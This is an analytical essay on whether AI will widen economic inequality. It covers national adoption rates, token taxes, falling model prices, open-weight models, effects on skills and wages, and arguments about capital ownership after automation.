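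A country can build frontier AI without being among its heaviest users. According to 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), the United States ranks 21st in AI adoption among working-age people, at 33.0 percent. The UAE leads with 73.3 percent, followed by Singapore with 64.3 percent, and Ireland, France and Norway are each just under 50 percent.

Microsoft calculates these figures from anonymous data on its own products, adjusted for each country's devices, internet access and population. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) warns that they cover only selected AI websites and apps, leave out AI inside other software, and are less certain for Russia, Iran and parts of China. Our World in Data also notes that several countries in Sub-Saharan Africa have identical values, because Microsoft uses the regional average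 where it has too little data for a country, so comparing those countries with one another is meaningless. The measure also counts a person who asked a chatbot one question the same as a programmer who runs agents all night.

Anthropic's *Economic Index* of September 2025 gives more detail on how people use AI, but covers only Claude. It divides a country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population, so a score above 1 means more use than population alone would predict. Israel scored 7.0 and Singapore 4.6. After adjusting for differences in tasks, people in low-use countries were more likely than those in high-use countries to hand Claude a whole task rather than work through it with Claude. The index cannot distinguish countries that use little AI from those that prefer another company's, and it is not a useful measure of AI use in China, where Anthropic does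 not offer Claude.

OpenAI's *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026) reports that, among more than 70 countries where ChatGPT is most popular, some used three times as much of its advanced reasoning per person as others, and that income alone did not explain the difference. OpenAI published this while launching a programme to help governments increase their use of AI, so it had an interest in finding a gap. None of these sources measures whether use made anyone richer. Anthropic said that AI may favour rich regions if heavier use brings larger productivity gains, in a passage quoted in Axios' *Anthropic data shows uneven AI adoption* (2025).

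### Gaining as a user

Some economists reply that countries can benefit from AI without building it. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* recommends "small AI" for developing countries, meaning cheap systems designed for particular tasks and suited to local languages and needs. On this view, the main obstacles are weak electricity, connectivity, skills and management, which a home-grown frontier model would not fix.

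The adoption figures support part of this reply. Of the ten countries with the highest AI use in 2026, five (the UAE, Norway, Spain, New Zealand and Qatar) had no AI chips for hire in the 2023 census. Some have built data centres since, but none of the five needed a long head start in compute to become a heavy user. But all five are rich, so they show only that a country with money and good internet can use AI heavily without building its own models.

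Users can benefit when foreign models improve, as in South Korea. Microsoft reports that the share of Koreans using AI rose by 43 percent between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, and links part of the rise to GPT-5, an OpenAI model that was much better at Korean. Use also grew quickly in Japan, but new government policies took effect there at about the same time, so the causes are hard to separate. American companies also have more reason to improve their models in Japanese than in Chichewa, the most widely spoken language in Malawi.

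For poorer countries the evidence is mostly anecdotal. Anthropic (2026) says that the World Health Organization's Africa office now writes its report on an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in under an hour, where it used to take up to a day. In Burkina Faso, an aid team used Claude to turn clinic registers into dashboards, which revealed a spike of 25,000 pneumonia cases. Anthropic sells Claude and chose these examples, which show faster paperwork and better information but not yet healthier patients. Still, users gain most easily from this kind of work, because they aren't competing with anyone who has a better model and the fee is small compared with the staff time saved.

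The reply is weaker for countries that export work that AI can do. More than half of India's use of Claude is for coding, compared with about a third worldwide. Indian software exporters may be becoming more productive, or they may be automating work that their foreign clients will soon automate themselves. The reply also does not address interrupted supply. Leicht could accept every example of a gain, since he expects the periphery to keep growing but to fall behind and lose influence.

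### Taxing tokens where people use them

A token tax would let user countries keep some of the money they spend on AI. Irwin and colleagues propose a surcharge that AI companies would pay to the government of the country where the customer is. At a rate of 10 percent, the Greek government would collect 10 cents on every $1 of tokens sold to a Greek customer, wherever the company had put its servers or its profits, which are easier to move than customers.

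AI companies could under-report the tokens they sell, so Irwin and colleagues want the cloud company that runs the model to check the count. If it could not check, the tax authority would charge a standard amount for that type of model, much as Norway does with oil. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the AI company's systems. Irwin and colleagues admit that only the inspections could work now. The rates would also have to vary by language, because the same sentence can take more tokens in one language than in another.

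As proposed, the tax would raise little because it exempts AI that businesses buy for their own use. The Portuguese company that replaced its clerk would pay nothing. Suppose a country has 10 million adults and 3 percent of them, roughly the American rate, subscribe to a chatbot for $20 a month. They would spend $72 million a year, and a 10 percent tax would raise $7.2 million. Extending the tax to businesses would raise more, but it would make AI more expensive for the firms that most need to keep up with foreign rivals. Companies could also avoid it by running open-weight models on their own machines. If sellers passed the tax on, some poorer users would stop paying for AI altogether.

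A small country would also have to withstand pressure from the United States. When European governments taxed the revenues of American internet companies, the United States threatened tariffs. Irwin and colleagues suggest that countries act in groups, as the EU did when it passed its data protection law despite American opposition. That might work for countries in a bloc with as many customers as the EU, but a country like Malawi, with few paying users and outside any such bloc, would have little to bargain with.

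## What narrows the gap: cheaper models, open weights and help for the less skilled

A country like Malawi would have less need to bargain if the AI its people want soon cost almost nothing. Many who doubt that the access divide will last expect this to happen. They point to falling prices, open-weight models, and experiments in which AI helped weaker workers more than strong ones.

### What last year's best model costs now

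The newest AI abilities are expensive, but the price of any given level of ability falls quickly. Epoch AI tracked the price of reaching chosen scores on six tests. The price of matching GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $40 in tokens this year would cost $1 next year and 2.5 cents the year after. The drop ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score, and Epoch AI warned that the fastest drops were recent and might not last.

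Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, tracked prices by class of product instead of by fixed score. The price of a token halved every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones, both faster than the two years traditionally quoted for computer chips. These declines are slower than Epoch AI's, partly because today's economy models are also much better than those of two years ago.

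Epoch AI attributes the falling prices to competition and greater efficiency. Once a company has trained a model, its main cost per answer is compute, and engineers keep finding ways to use less of it. Alibaba's Qwen3 has 235 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, but uses only 22 billion of them at a time. Developers can also train a small model on a large one's answers, a method called distillation. The small model gains some of the large one's ability and is much cheaper to run. Competition forces companies to share these savings with customers.

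凤凰网's *美国企业开源AI支出89%流向中国模型，调用量连续28周超美国* (2026) reports that Lindy, a San Francisco start-up with 25 staff, was paying more each month for Anthropic's Claude than for its payroll. In June 2026 Lindy made DeepSeek-V4, a Chinese open-weight model, its default. It says that its costs fell by about 95 percent and that the new model succeeded as often as the old one but answered slightly more slowly.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Price of Progress* that much of the recent progress on advanced tests came from using more expensive models. Epoch AI accepts that new abilities are expensive at first but expects the price of each to start falling soon. If so, people with little money will eventually get every ability, but later than those who can pay more.

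The delay does little harm in work with a fixed standard, such as filling in a benefits form. In a lawsuit or a bid for a contract, someone using last year's model may still lose to someone using this year's, however little the older model costs.

### How far open-weight models trail

Open-weight models shorten the delay. A closed model is usually controlled by one developer, who sets the price and can cut customers off. When a developer publishes a model's weights, any number of companies can host it and compete on price, and nobody can withdraw copies already downloaded. This protects foreign customers from the sudden loss of access that worries Leicht, at least until they need a newer model.

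Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several estimates of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has made its own estimates in a test of DeepSeek V4 Pro and in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

| Who measured | Published | What they measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability, average | About 3 months |
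| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | General ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General ability of GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

The estimates differ partly because they come from different tests. Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes GLM-5.2, placed it between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability. CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI wrote itself and that had not leaked into training data. A model can do well on a public test because the questions were in its training data, so the longer estimates of the lag are probably a better guide to performance on unfamiliar work.

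Open-weight models sometimes catch up on particular tasks. In July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI on the evaluator Arena's tests of front-end coding, which is programming what users see on screen. On Arena's broader text ranking it finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, and cost 40 percent less. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) overstated these results, since Epoch AI still found lags of about half a year that autumn.

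A lag of a few months can also mean a large gap in ability. On Epoch AI's test of questions about photographs of IKEA furniture being built, the best score rose from 28 to 80 percent in ten months. If it rose steadily, a model seven months behind would score about 36 points lower than the leader. When progress speeds up, followers can stay the same number of months behind while the gap in ability grows.

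Hardware adds to the delay for anyone who wants to run a model at home. Kimi K3 is unusually large for an open-weight model, so running it takes far more than an ordinary computer. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year.

A model half a year behind the leading ones can still beat slow defenders. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, a newer Z.ai model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. Cheap access therefore helps criminals as well as everyone else, and the people most exposed are those who have nobody to look after their computers.

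### Who uses open-weight models

Developers who shop around for models have moved to Chinese ones in large numbers. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models, Chinese models handled 116 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens used in the first full week of November 2026, their twenty-eighth week in a row ahead of American models. Most businesses buy their AI elsewhere. The payments company Ramp, cited in Fortune (2026), found that 6.1 percent of businesses that spend on AI paid for platforms offering open-weight and Chinese models in July, up from 4.5 percent in January. Kulp (2026), in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, found that open-weight models were far from the norm in large companies, though more popular in highly regulated industries. A bank or hospital that runs a model on its own machines does not have to send customers'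 data to anyone.

The firms that have switched mostly use open-weight models for routine work. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase made GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.7 the defaults for its engineers and moved jobs such as reviewing code and summarising documents away from American frontier models. It cut its AI spending by almost half while its token use kept growing. Raffi Krikorian, the technology chief of Firefox's maker, Mozilla, told Chan and O'Brien (2026) in an interview for *Cheaper, open and intelligent* that he had used GLM-5.2 for his calendar, documents and email before moving many daily tasks to Kimi K3.

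These users have engineers, and most have money, so they were never have-nots. Frazier's restaurant owner in Laredo is unlikely to host a model herself, but she benefits if the company behind her chatbot switches to a cheaper model and uses the savings to give her more than five exchanges.

Spending figures suggest that many businesses think the most advanced models are worth paying extra for. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a report on business use of AI, estimates that open-weight models handle 19 percent of tokens, up from 11 percent a year earlier, but receive only 4 percent of spending. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google collect 69 percent of what businesses spend on using AI, up from 50 percent. 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, gives the average prices from the same report: $0.13 per million tokens for open-weight models and $0.70 for closed ones. Customers would hardly pay five times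 as much if a model from half a year ago served them equally well. However, Menlo has invested in Anthropic, and some of the price difference may pay for convenience, support or avoiding Chinese products rather than for greater ability.

The supply of new open-weight models is also less secure than access to those already released. Chinese models account for 89 percent of American businesses' spending on open-weight AI, and Kimi alone for 61 percent, but 凤凰网 reports that the companies making money from this are not the ones that develop the models. A developer that earns little from publishing its weights may stop publishing them. In Epoch AI's database, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus and Meta's Muse Spark, both from the spring of 2026, are available only as hosted services, although both companies have published the weights of other models.

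Washington may also make it harder for followers to catch up with the leaders. Chan and O'Brien report that the Trump administration accused Moonshot of using covert, though not necessarily illegal, methods to build Kimi K3 from Anthropic's Fable. China's government calls accusations of illicit distillation groundless. If the accusation is right, followers depend partly on the leaders' models, and better defences against distillation would make them take longer to catch up. The new limits on renting chips may have the same effect.

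### Who gains most from the same tool

Even with equal access, people would not get equal results, and the early experiments suggested that AI would help the less skilled most. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment*, summarise a study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which customer support agents working with an AI assistant resolved 14 percent more problems an hour on average. Novices and less skilled agents improved by 34 percent, while experienced ones hardly improved. Noy and Zhang's 2023 experiment on professional writing found the same pattern, as did a study of management consultants that year.

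Later results have been less uniform. In a randomised experiment in 2026, Cruces and colleagues tested whether AI narrows the gap between more and less educated workers, and again the less skilled gained more. Roldán Monés found the opposite in a university debating competition, where AI made the stronger debaters 12 percent more likely to win and did little for the weaker ones.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb explain the difference by separating prediction, which is estimating how likely each outcome is, from judgment, which is deciding how much each outcome matters. AI narrows differences in prediction and widens differences in judgment. A support agent mostly has to predict which answer will fix a customer's problem. An experienced agent has learned this from thousands of calls, and the AI gives a novice much the same knowledge on the first day. In a debate, the AI supplies both sides with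 many arguments, and the better debater is better at recognising which ones are worth using.

This explanation fits the results, but it rests on few studies. Agrawal and colleagues originally cited another study, about scientific discovery, but removed it after MIT said it had no confidence in the research. It is also hard to tell in advance how much of a job is judgment. In early 2025, AI slowed down some experienced programmers even though they presumably had plenty of judgment.

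Even where novices gain most from AI, employers may need fewer of them. If a novice resolves 34 percent more problems an hour and the number of customers stays the same, the company needs about 25 percent fewer novice hours. *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that entry-level hiring has fallen sharply since late 2022 in the office occupations most exposed to AI, while employment of older workers in those occupations has held steady or grown. Other causes may have contributed, but the fall in hiring is compatible with the gains for novices, because an experiment that compares people who already have the job doesn't measure the effect on those who were never hired.

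### What simpler tasks do to wages

To estimate the effect on the whole labour market, Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, built a model in which each occupation is a bundle of tasks. A worker's output in a task is

y = ℓ × γ × f(h, r)

where ℓ is the time spent on it, γ is how productive people are at it in general, h is the worker's skills and r is the skill the task requires. The function f is lower when the worker's skills fall short of the requirement. AI can change this in three ways. Augmentation raises γ, so everyone does the task faster. Automation lets a machine do the task instead. Simplification lowers r, so the task needs less skill.

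Althoff and Reichardt measure skill on a scale from 1 to 7. Using the careers of Americans first surveyed in 1979, they estimate that a worker who falls one point short of a task's requirement in one skill is 4.3 percent less productive at that task. Suppose that drafting a contract requires a verbal skill of 5 and a clerk has 4. If AI lowers the requirement to 4, the clerk's shortfall disappears, while a lawyer with a skill of 5 gains nothing because she already met the old requirement. The gain on one task is small, but gains can add up across an occupation's many tasks and the five kinds of skill in the model. Lower requirements also let the clerk compete for jobs that used to be out of reach.

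The researchers had language models rate how far AI could augment, automate or simplify each task, under slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the moderate case, average wages rise by 28 percent in the long run. The 90–10 ratio, which divides the wage of someone paid more than 90 percent of workers by the wage of someone paid more than 10 percent, falls by 24 percent. A well-paid worker who earned five times as much as a badly paid one before AI would earn 3.8 times as much afterwards. The ratio falls by 13 percent under slow progress and 33 percent under rapid progress. Simplification causes the whole fall in inequality, which would rise slightly without it. Augmentation and automation raise the average wage.

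Highly paid workers lose their advantage because more people can now do their work. In the model, law and philosophy degrees lose value while engineering degrees gain it, and office jobs shrink while construction grows. Radiology is a partial test, since about two-thirds of American radiology departments use AI. Between 2016 and 2024 the number of radiologists grew by 23 percent, against 10 percent for all workers, but their wages grew by 30 percent, against 37 percent for all workers. We would expect this if AI made the work simpler, although an ageing population could also explain the extra jobs.

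The effects are much smaller once Althoff and Reichardt include the cost of adopting AI. From surveys of who used AI at work in 2024, they estimate that training and reorganisation cost the equivalent of 28 percent of a worker's output for the slowest-learning quarter of workers and 22 percent for the fastest-learning quarter. The 90–10 ratio then falls by 15 percent instead of 24, and average wages rise by only 0.3 percent. Adoption costs have probably fallen since 2024 as the tools have become easier to use, so the true effects may lie between the two sets of estimates.

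The model also has no unemployment and counts only wages, so it cannot show what happens to people no employer wants, or to the gap between workers and the owners of AI capital. In every scenario, there are still occupations in which people do something AI cannot, whereas in the underclass theory there are none.

### Novices who do not become experts

People learn by doing work that is slightly too hard for them, so they learn less when tasks are made easier. In Althoff and Reichardt's model, workers end up with lower skills on average, especially verbal and technical ones. The lost learning outweighs the direct benefit of simplification and takes about 3 percent off the average wage.

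Afrouzi and colleagues put learning at the centre of their model. A junior lawyer, for example, learns by reviewing contracts for years before she advises clients. In the model, workers learn at a speed proportional to the number of tasks left for them, meaning all the tasks in the economy minus those AI does. Suppose a law firm has 100 kinds of task and AI does 30, so juniors learn from 70. Cheaper AI might do 60. If it also helps senior lawyers offer new services, bringing the total to 150, juniors learn from 90 and progress faster than before. If the total only reaches 110, they learn from 50 and progress more slowly.

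No firm has much reason to care which of these happens. A trained lawyer can leave for a competitor, so the firm that gave her the practice does not get the full benefit. A junior could offer to work for less in return for practice, but one person's offer would not change what the firm automates. Firms as a group therefore automate too much and create too few new tasks.

In the April 2026 version of the model, an economy where people learn a lot on the job can settle into either of two states. In the state with more learning, cheaper AI speeds up learning and raises living standards. In the other, cheaper AI replaces more entry-level work until learning on the job stops, which Afrouzi and colleagues call a "human-capital trap". Firms make about the same profit in both, so the loss falls almost entirely on workers. To keep the economy out of the trap, they propose a tax on profits from automating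 existing tasks and a subsidy, at the same rate, for creating new ones. A tax on all AI could backfire by also discouraging the creation of new tasks.

Afrouzi and colleagues changed their conclusions that summer. In their new slides, people's existing skill determines which state the economy moves towards, so a country with many experienced workers starts with an advantage. Moderately cheap AI increases learning because new tasks outnumber automated ones, but very cheap AI ends it. A fall in price that gives poor users last year's best model can therefore also remove the junior jobs in which they would have learned to use it well.

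In a randomized experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026), workers assigned to use AI learned fewer of the skills they would need to advance. The experiment does not show whether they would have caught up later, or whether they will still need those skills if AI keeps improving. In a survey by the consulting firm BCG, 53 percent of business leaders named slower development of junior staff as a concern. If they are right, people who became experts before AI will keep an advantage that newcomers with the same tools cannot easily gain.

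The summer slides present the end of learning as less worrying than the April paper does. When AI is cheap enough, even a planner who wanted the greatest total consumption would let workers stop learning, because machines would do the work for less. Government action would help only at intermediate AI prices. But in the slides' model, every household also gets a share of firms' profits, so people still have an income when nobody needs their labour. In the April version, the profits went to a negligible number of households.

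## Why owners of capital might stay ahead for good

A household that gets a share of company profits still has an income if nobody will pay for its work, but few American households could live on that income. The richest 1 percent own 54 percent of the publicly traded shares that American households hold, and the poorer half own 1 percent. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Stanford economist Trammell and podcast host Patel ask what would happen if machines did all the work while ownership stayed this unequal. They conclude that, without heavy taxes on capital, nearly everything would eventually belong to whoever was richest when machines took over, or to their heirs.

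Trammell and Patel take the core of their argument from the French economist Thomas Piketty. He wrote in 2013 that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next, because the rich save more and earn higher returns, until wars or spendthrift heirs break up their fortunes. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past but will be right about a future with advanced AI. Their prediction requires that machines become good substitutes for workers, that a few people own most of the machines, that the largest owners pull away from the rest, and that nobody takes their wealth from them. Critics have disputed each of these conditions.

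### From hammers to robots

Capital means everything productive except labour, from a barber's scissors to a data centre. Until now, it has needed people to use it. A worker with two hands gains little from a third hammer, so as owners buy more hammers, they earn less on each one and the workers who use them earn more. Trammell and Patel compare the owners to a small group who hold every oasis in a desert. Any one of them can get richer by digging a new oasis, but if they all dig until the desert becomes a swamp, the price of water collapses and their combined income falls.

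Robots that can swing the hammers would remove this limit. Economists measure how easily capital replaces labour with the elasticity of substitution, *s*. In the standard model where *s* is constant, output Y depends on the amount of capital K and the amount of labour L:

Y = [a × K^((s−1)/s) + (1−a) × L^((s−1)/s)]^(s/(s−1))

Here *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that gives capital's weight in production. In a competitive market, a unit of capital earns what one more unit would add to output, which is a × (Y/K)^(1/s), and a unit of labour earns (1−a) × (Y/L)^(1/s). Multiplying these by K and L and dividing one by the other gives the split of income:

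capital's share ÷ labour's share = (a/(1−a)) × (K/L)^((s−1)/s)

If *s* is above 1, the exponent is positive, and more capital per worker raises capital's share. If *s* is below 1, more capital lowers it. Suppose capital starts with 40 percent of income and labour with 60, and that we choose units in which K and L both equal 1, so that a/(1−a) is 2/3. Then the amount of capital per worker rises 100 times:

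| Elasticity | Capital's share | Total income | Wages | Owners' income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 1.7 times as high | 2.7 times as high | Falls by 97% |
| 1 | 40% | 6.3 times as high | 6.3 times as high | 6.3 times as high |
| 2 | 87% | 21 times as high | 4.6 times as high | 46 times as high |

The first row is the swamp. In the last row, owners take almost all income, yet wages still rise more than fourfold, so workers' share of income can shrink without making them poor. Trammell and Patel's claim is about inequality, and they accept that wages might be very high even in a fully automated economy.

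AI can also raise *a* by taking over tasks that people used to do, and wages can then fall outright. If *a* rose from 0.4 to 0.9 while K and L stayed the same, workers would lose five-sixths of their pay. The British economist David Ricardo came to worry about this possibility. He told Parliament in 1819 that machinery would not harm workers, but by 1821 he had written that it was "often very injurious" to them (Krugman 2026, *Technology, Capital and Skills*).

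Trammell and Patel have good evidence that *s* has been below 1 in the past. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found this result robust for the United States. They add that inventors have mostly tried to save labour, which suggests that labour was the scarce input. And if capital could already have multiplied without workers, growth would have sped up, but the leading economies have grown at a roughly steady rate for centuries. However, all this evidence comes from machines that needed operators, so it doesn't establish the elasticity for machines that don't.

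### Work that people want from other people

A common reply is that some work will always need a person. In *Escape the Permanent Underclass*, Taylor (2026) bases his optimism on the Baumol effect, in which a boom in one industry raises pay in others that compete for the same workers. If an electrician can earn $150 an hour fitting out data centres, homeowners will have to pay close to that to get an air conditioner repaired. On this view, hairdressers and therapists will be able to charge more as AI becomes more capable.

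Trammell and Patel agree that this would happen as long as some important work still needed people, and say labour's share might even rise, but they doubt that such work will last. They add that their conclusion would hold even if people kept some jobs, provided each human service had a machine alternative that customers found fairly close, so that they did not move their spending to the human version as the machine version became plentiful.

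The dispute is about how people will spend their money when they are much richer. Suppose everyone, however rich, spent 30 percent of their income on childcare, live music and other things they would accept only from a person. Labour's share of income could then never fall far below 30 percent, no matter how good robots became. For Trammell and Patel to be right, the percentage spent on such things has to keep shrinking towards zero. Nobody has lived in an economy that could test this, though people already pay extra for live concerts when recordings cost almost nothing.

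Taylor also appeals to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. An AI busy with valuable work leaves less valuable tasks to people. However, this protects wages only while AI is scarce. If a robot that cuts hair as well as a barber costs €2 an hour to run, the barber cannot charge more than about €2 an hour unless customers prefer a human. People would still have something to sell, but the price may be too low to live on. Taylor suggests that an AI as adaptable as a person might cost as much as one. That may be true of the newest models, but the price of any given ability has been falling at least ninefold a year on the tests that Epoch AI tracked.

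### Workers' share so far

If machines are already replacing workers on a large scale, labour's share of income should be falling, and on the most-quoted measure it is. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts the share at 52.7 percent for American businesses outside farming in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. It was 63.9 percent in early 2000, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*. On a broader measure, pay and benefits fell to 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the same quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 may be the only year since 1929 in which workers get less than half.

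The economist Jared Bernstein explains in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?* that workers' share of income falls when productivity grows faster than real (inflation-adjusted) pay. In the year to the third quarter, productivity grew by 2.4 percent and real hourly pay by 0.7 percent, so workers became a little better off while their share of income shrank.

Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, attributes much of the next stage of the decline to the AI building boom. He argues that spending on data centres is crowding out other investment, especially in housing and manufacturing. A data centre employs very few people for the huge amount of capital it uses. The same money spent on a factory or office block would employ many more, so demand for labour is lower than it would otherwise have been. Krugman expects slower wage growth and possibly falling real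 wages, but not mass unemployment. This mechanism depends on the building boom rather than on AI doing people's jobs, so it could weaken if the boom ended, whereas Trammell and Patel's would not.

The economist Brent Neiman has an explanation that begins before AI. He and his colleagues found that labour's share had fallen in most countries they studied, including Germany and Japan, which have strong unions or labour laws. It had generally fallen most where computing and communications equipment had become cheapest, and they concluded that firms were replacing workers with machines. Neiman thinks AI is a leading candidate for the rapid fall of the past five quarters. If he is right about the earlier decline, the elasticity was already above 1 before AI arrived, which conflicts with the studies that Trammell and Patel rely on. AI would then change less than they predict, but the process they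 fear would be further along.

Some economists think the fall is exaggerated. In DiSalvo and York, in *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income*, the two Tax Foundation economists divide each dollar of gross domestic income in the second quarter of 2026 as follows:

| Where the dollar went | Cents |
|---|---|
| Pay and benefits | 50.4 |
| Replacing worn-out buildings, equipment and software | Nearly 17 |
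| Profits after tax, interest and rent | Nearly 17 |
| Taxes on production and imports, less subsidies | 7.0 |
| Income of proprietorships and partnerships | 6.7 |
| Corporate income taxes | 2.8 |

Labour gets 68.3 percent of income if depreciation and taxes are excluded, because money that replaces worn-out machines can't be spent on anything else and tariffs go to the government. That is close to its level of about 69 percent in the late 1940s but below the 75 percent it reached in the 1970s. This fairly corrects claims of a 50–50 split between workers and owners, but capital's share still rose from 17 percent in 2000 to 22.6 percent by DiSalvo and York's own figures. They note that the largest jump came in 2020 and 2021, before the current AI tools existed.

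Smith, Yagan and colleagues (2022), in *The Rise of Pass-Throughs and the Decline of the Labor Share*, found that a third of the fall in the corporate labour share between 1978 and 2017 came from firms changing their legal form to save tax, which turned the owners' pay into profit. A doctor who owns her practice may now count as a capitalist while doing the same work as before. Bernstein accepts this estimate but still thinks the rest of the decline reflects workers' weaker position.

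Long (2026), in *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income*, reports that dividends and interest grew 52 percent between early 2015 and early 2026, while wages and salaries grew 68 percent. Most of the growth in company profits came from money that firms kept and reinvested, which grew 168 percent. Long sees this as good for the country. But reinvested profits still belong to the shareholders and usually make their shares more valuable. Trammell and Patel expect the winners to reinvest in just this way.

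Haver Analytics, using data up to the first quarter of 2026, says an AI-driven fall "hasn't happened yet". Neiman's disagreement concerns only a few quarters, too short a period to separate the effects of AI from those of tariffs, inflation and the building boom.

### Who would own the machines

If capital earned nearly all income, a country's incomes would become as unequal as its wealth. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before taxes and benefits and 0.75 for wealth. With capital earning nearly all income, the income figure would rise to about 0.75 if everyone held the same mix of assets. The highest income figure on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

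Trammell and Patel think a Gini coefficient of 0.75 is too low, because the rich and the poor own different things. About half of the wealth of poorer Americans is in property, usually the family home, which does not help build robots. Company shares will gain more from automation, and the Gini coefficient for share ownership is probably well over 0.9. The fastest-growing companies may be private ones, which ordinary savers can rarely buy into. Private firms held 8 percent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 percent now.

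A critic can reply that competition will erode these gains. If many companies offer equally good AI, none of them can charge much for it, and the owners' extra profits go to customers through lower prices. Trammell and Patel concede part of this. Most of the gains from railways went to people who bought and sold goods that trains could carry cheaply, and little went to the railways' owners. Many customers now gain in the same way from cheap open-weight models.

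Competition gives us good reason to doubt that the current AI companies will stay dominant, but less reason to expect workers to share in the gains. If AI becomes cheap, more of the income may go to the owners of chips, power stations or land, and that would not make workers scarce again. Competition also cannot push the return on capital below what machines can produce. If a robot factory could build a copy of itself in a year, its owner would have little reason to accept a 5 percent annual return elsewhere.

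Wear and tear could do more to hold returns down. In Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht disputes the claims that labour's share will fall to zero and that only a global tax could contain inequality. He wants to treat several matters separately, including how fast equipment wears out. Trammell and Patel themselves cite an estimate that the chips used for AI lose 30 percent of their value a year. At that rate, an owner who rents out a data centre for 40 percent of its cost each year would keep only 10 percent as a real return.

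### How gaps grow among the owners

Even at a modest return, owners' wealth diverges if some of them save more. Suppose two sisters each inherit $1 million and earn 10 percent a year. One saves 90 percent of her return, so her wealth grows by 9 percent a year, while the other saves half and grows hers by 5 percent. With continuous compounding, after 50 years the first has about $90 million and the second about $12 million, a ratio of e^((0.09 − 0.05) × 50), or about 7.4. At a return of 5 percent the ratio would be only 2.7, so how fast the gap grows depends heavily on the net return.

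Richer people also tend to earn higher returns, because they can pay for better advice and invest in companies that are closed to small savers. If two owners start with the same wealth and save 90 percent of their returns, one who earns 12 percent a year will be about 2.5 times as rich after 50 years as one who earns 10 percent. AI might narrow the gap in returns by making it easier to pool small savings and to judge the value of private firms, but Trammell and Patel think the gap is unlikely to vanish.

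Today, people with good ideas and little money often overtake richer people by starting companies that outgrow the old firms. Trammell and Patel expect this to end once AI systems can found and run companies, because the new fortunes would then go to whoever owned the AI. *The only Permanent Underclass are the ones who believe it is permanent*, a post on the blog swyx.io, accepts that gaps will widen but argues that AI makes it easier to move between classes, because tiny teams with agents can now do very well. Both views may be right at different times. Cheap agents help founders with no money as long as the agents need a person to direct them, but after that an investor can fund many start-ups without founders.

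Family fortunes have also shrunk when an heir spent them. After full automation, an heir who spent the family's capital could never earn it back, and neither could her children. Trammell and Patel therefore expect families to use trusts more often to stop descendants from spending the capital. An ageing population would add to the inequality. Young people now save from their wages for retirement, but without wages they would have to wait for an inheritance. If people lived much longer, most might be poor until their last decades.

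The same reasoning applies to countries. Poor countries have grown faster than rich ones in recent decades by bringing in machines that made their underused workers more productive. If machines could produce without workers, poor countries could no longer catch up this way, and each country's income would roughly reflect the capital it already had. Oil or minerals would help some countries, but natural resources earn only about 5 percent of the world's income, and foreigners own many of those in the developing world. Leicht's "middle powers" would at least start with capital, while a country like Malawi would have very little.

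### Losing the power to refuse

Losing the bargaining power that comes from being able to refuse work may be worse for people than losing money. Taylor writes, "You can’t go on strike if ChatGPT can break the picket line." He traces rights such as the weekend and the minimum wage to owners' need for motivated staff.

Governments depend on their people in the same way. A modern state needs skilled workers to pay taxes and soldiers to obey orders, so it has had good reasons to educate people, keep them healthy and give them some freedom. A government that could run its economy and army with machines would lose those reasons, even if it still cared about people from habit or conviction. A generous basic income wouldn't replace the lost leverage, because people would have nothing to withhold if the government refused to raise their income.

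Wealth would also buy more than it does today. Jeff Bezos started his rocket company, Blue Origin, two years before Elon Musk started SpaceX and had far more money at the time, yet SpaceX pulled far ahead. Exceptional people are hard to hire even with a lot of money, because they are hard to identify and often care more about the work than the pay. An investor could copy an exceptional AI as many times as the budget allowed. Poorer rivals, who now sometimes win by having a better team, would lose that advantage.

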